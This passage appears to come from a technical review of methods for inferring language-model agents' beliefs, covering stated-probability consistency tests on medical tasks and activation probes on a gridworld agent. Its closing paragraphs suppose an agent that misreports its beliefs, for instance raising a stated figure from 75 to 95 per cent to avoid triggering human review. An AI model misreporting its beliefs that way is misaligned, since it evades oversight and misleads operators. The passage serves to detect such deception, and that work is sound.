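When an agent is mistaken about its environment, the observer wants to recover the agent's model rather than the true one. Richens and colleagues show that their algorithm can also do this if the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to that model. This assumes that the agent has such a model and mostly follows it. An agent that knows its environment well but plans badly may not meet this condition, and the algorithm may then miss much of what the agent knows.

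### Comparing stated probabilities with decisions

A language model can also state its probabilities. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these statements are consistent with the model's decisions, without assuming that they knew the model's utilities. They allowed for random errors, as long as the model tends to choose options with higher expected utility.

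The first test is whether an agent's stated probabilities include all the relevant information that its decisions reveal. Suppose the coding agent gives each of 100 patches a 60 per cent chance of being sound, then merges 50 and holds the other 50. If 36 of the merged patches turn out to be sound, but only 24 of the held ones, its decisions contain information that its stated probabilities left out. If the agent had chosen between the patches by tossing a coin, we would expect no such difference.

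The second test is whether decisions move in the right direction as the stated probability changes. The coding agent should merge more often when it gives a higher probability of "sound". With more than two actions, the choices must shift towards actions that are relatively better in the state that has become more likely.

Yamin and colleagues used four medical tasks. Two came from patient records, for heart disease and diabetes, and two from an expert's probability models of fever and crying in children. They tested GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout, none of which is a current frontier system. For each of 200 cases per task, each model gave a probability in one conversation and, in another, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred. They repeated this five times.

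All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second predictor. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and 5 to 6 per cent for the other three models. Nine combinations clearly passed the second test. Another six were consistent with a weaker version that allows decisions to stay the same as the probability rises. The remaining combination, Llama 4 Scout on the fever task, violated even the weaker version.

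One explanation is that the models use information that their stated numbers leave out. Random variation in those numbers would also make the decisions informative, as would a preference that depends on the evidence. For example, if a model tends to defer when a patient is old, whatever the risk, and older patients are ill more often, its deferrals will help to predict illness. Yamin and colleagues deliberately count such a tendency as part of the model's belief, because any behaviour would fit if utilities could depend on the evidence.

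Passing both tests would show only that a nearly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have produced the same data. It wouldn't prove that the model believes them, because a system that misreported its beliefs and adjusted its decisions to match could also pass.

### Reading beliefs from activations

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for beliefs in a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A small open model, gpt-oss-20b, had to navigate a nine-by-nine grid, pick up a key and open a locked door to reach a goal. At each step it received a text map and chose one of four directions. It made 3,194 decisions over 200 attempts.

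The researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers, to predict the agent's position and the status of the key and door from the activations. They treated the resulting probabilities as the agent's beliefs. They then used the agent's choices to infer how much it valued each state, assuming it was more likely to move to states it valued more.

Let $q(s)$ be the decoded probability of state $s$, and let $v(s,a)$ be the inferred value of the state that action $a$ leads to. The agent's expected regret is how much it loses, on average, compared with an agent that knows the state and always picks the best action. Okcu and colleagues split this regret into two parts:

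$$\underbrace{\max_{a'}E_q[v(s,a')]-E_q[v(s,a)]}_{\text{belief–action gap}}\;+\;\underbrace{E_q\big[\max_{a'}v(s,a')\big]-\max_{a'}E_q[v(s,a')]}_{\text{value of missing information}}.$$

In the patch decision without a test, an agent that knew the patch's condition would have an expected utility of $0.6+0.4\times0.7=0.88$. If the coding agent merges, its expected utility is 0.6, so its regret is 0.28. Of this, 0.1 is a belief–action gap, because holding was better by its own beliefs, and 0.18 comes from missing information. If it holds, only the 0.18 remains.

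The researchers measured both parts before and after the model reasoned. For the first measurement, they made it choose immediately.

| Average over all decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of missing information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |

Reasoning brought the model's actions closer to those that would be best given its decoded beliefs and inferred values. The gap shrank by a similar proportion overall and in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was correct both before and after reasoning, where it fell from 0.514 to 0.288. But the decoded beliefs became less precise. In states that weren't in their training data, the probes identified the agent's exact position 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards.

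These numbers depend heavily on the quality of the probes and the inferred values. The map showed the agent's exact position, so some of the "missing information" may be information the probes failed to find. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of new actions before reasoning and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing among four directions. The researchers also fitted the values separately for each measurement, so the gap may have shrunk partly because the fitted values changed.

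The model's reports give simpler evidence that it doesn't always act on correct information. In three illustrative cases, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but went that way anyway. The researchers also interrupted the model's reasoning at many points and asked for its current choice. In 161 cases, its choice changed from an optimal action to a worse one. In 66 of these, all six of its reports about its surroundings were correct both before and after the change.

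Okcu and colleagues then tested what would change the model's choice. When they gave it part of the reasoning from a different decision, it favoured that decision's action, with an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, so the text clearly influenced its choice. Pushing its activations in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action only 3.6 per cent of the time, no better than a random push of the same size. This failure doesn't show that the activations have no effect on the choice, because other edits might work, and these didn't target the model's beliefs about its position.

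### When the measures disagree

Suppose the coding agent states that a patch has a 75 per cent chance of being sound, a probe gives 90 per cent, and the switch point implies 60 per cent. The operator should first check the assumptions behind the 60 per cent. If "nothing ships" actually has a utility of about 0.81, a switch at 0.25 implies a belief of 0.75, and the agent's statement matches its choices. The operator should also check that the agent had the same evidence each time and believed what it was told about the replacement.

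If the disagreement remains, the best figure to use depends on what the operator wants to know. To predict whether the agent will merge similar patches, the operator should use the belief of 0.6 and the utility of 0.7, because that pair fits the agent's choices. To decide whether the patch is safe, the operator should check all three measures against records of earlier patches and use the most accurate one. That could be the probe, even if the agent never uses the information the probe detects.

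To find out whether the agent uses the belief that a probe decodes from its activations, researchers have to change that belief and watch what the agent does. If editing the activations so that the probe reads a probability of 30 per cent makes the agent hold patches it would otherwise merge, and random edits of the same size don't, the decoded information probably affects its choice. If the agent's choice doesn't change, either the agent doesn't use that information or the edit failed to change the part it uses.

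An agent whose statements don't match its actions may be lying, but the mismatch could also come from noise, a misunderstood question or a failure to act on what it knows. Better evidence of lying would be a statement that changes with the agent's incentives while its choices stay the same. For example, the agent might raise its stated figure from 75 to 95 per cent whenever a lower one would trigger a human review, but keep switching at 0.25.
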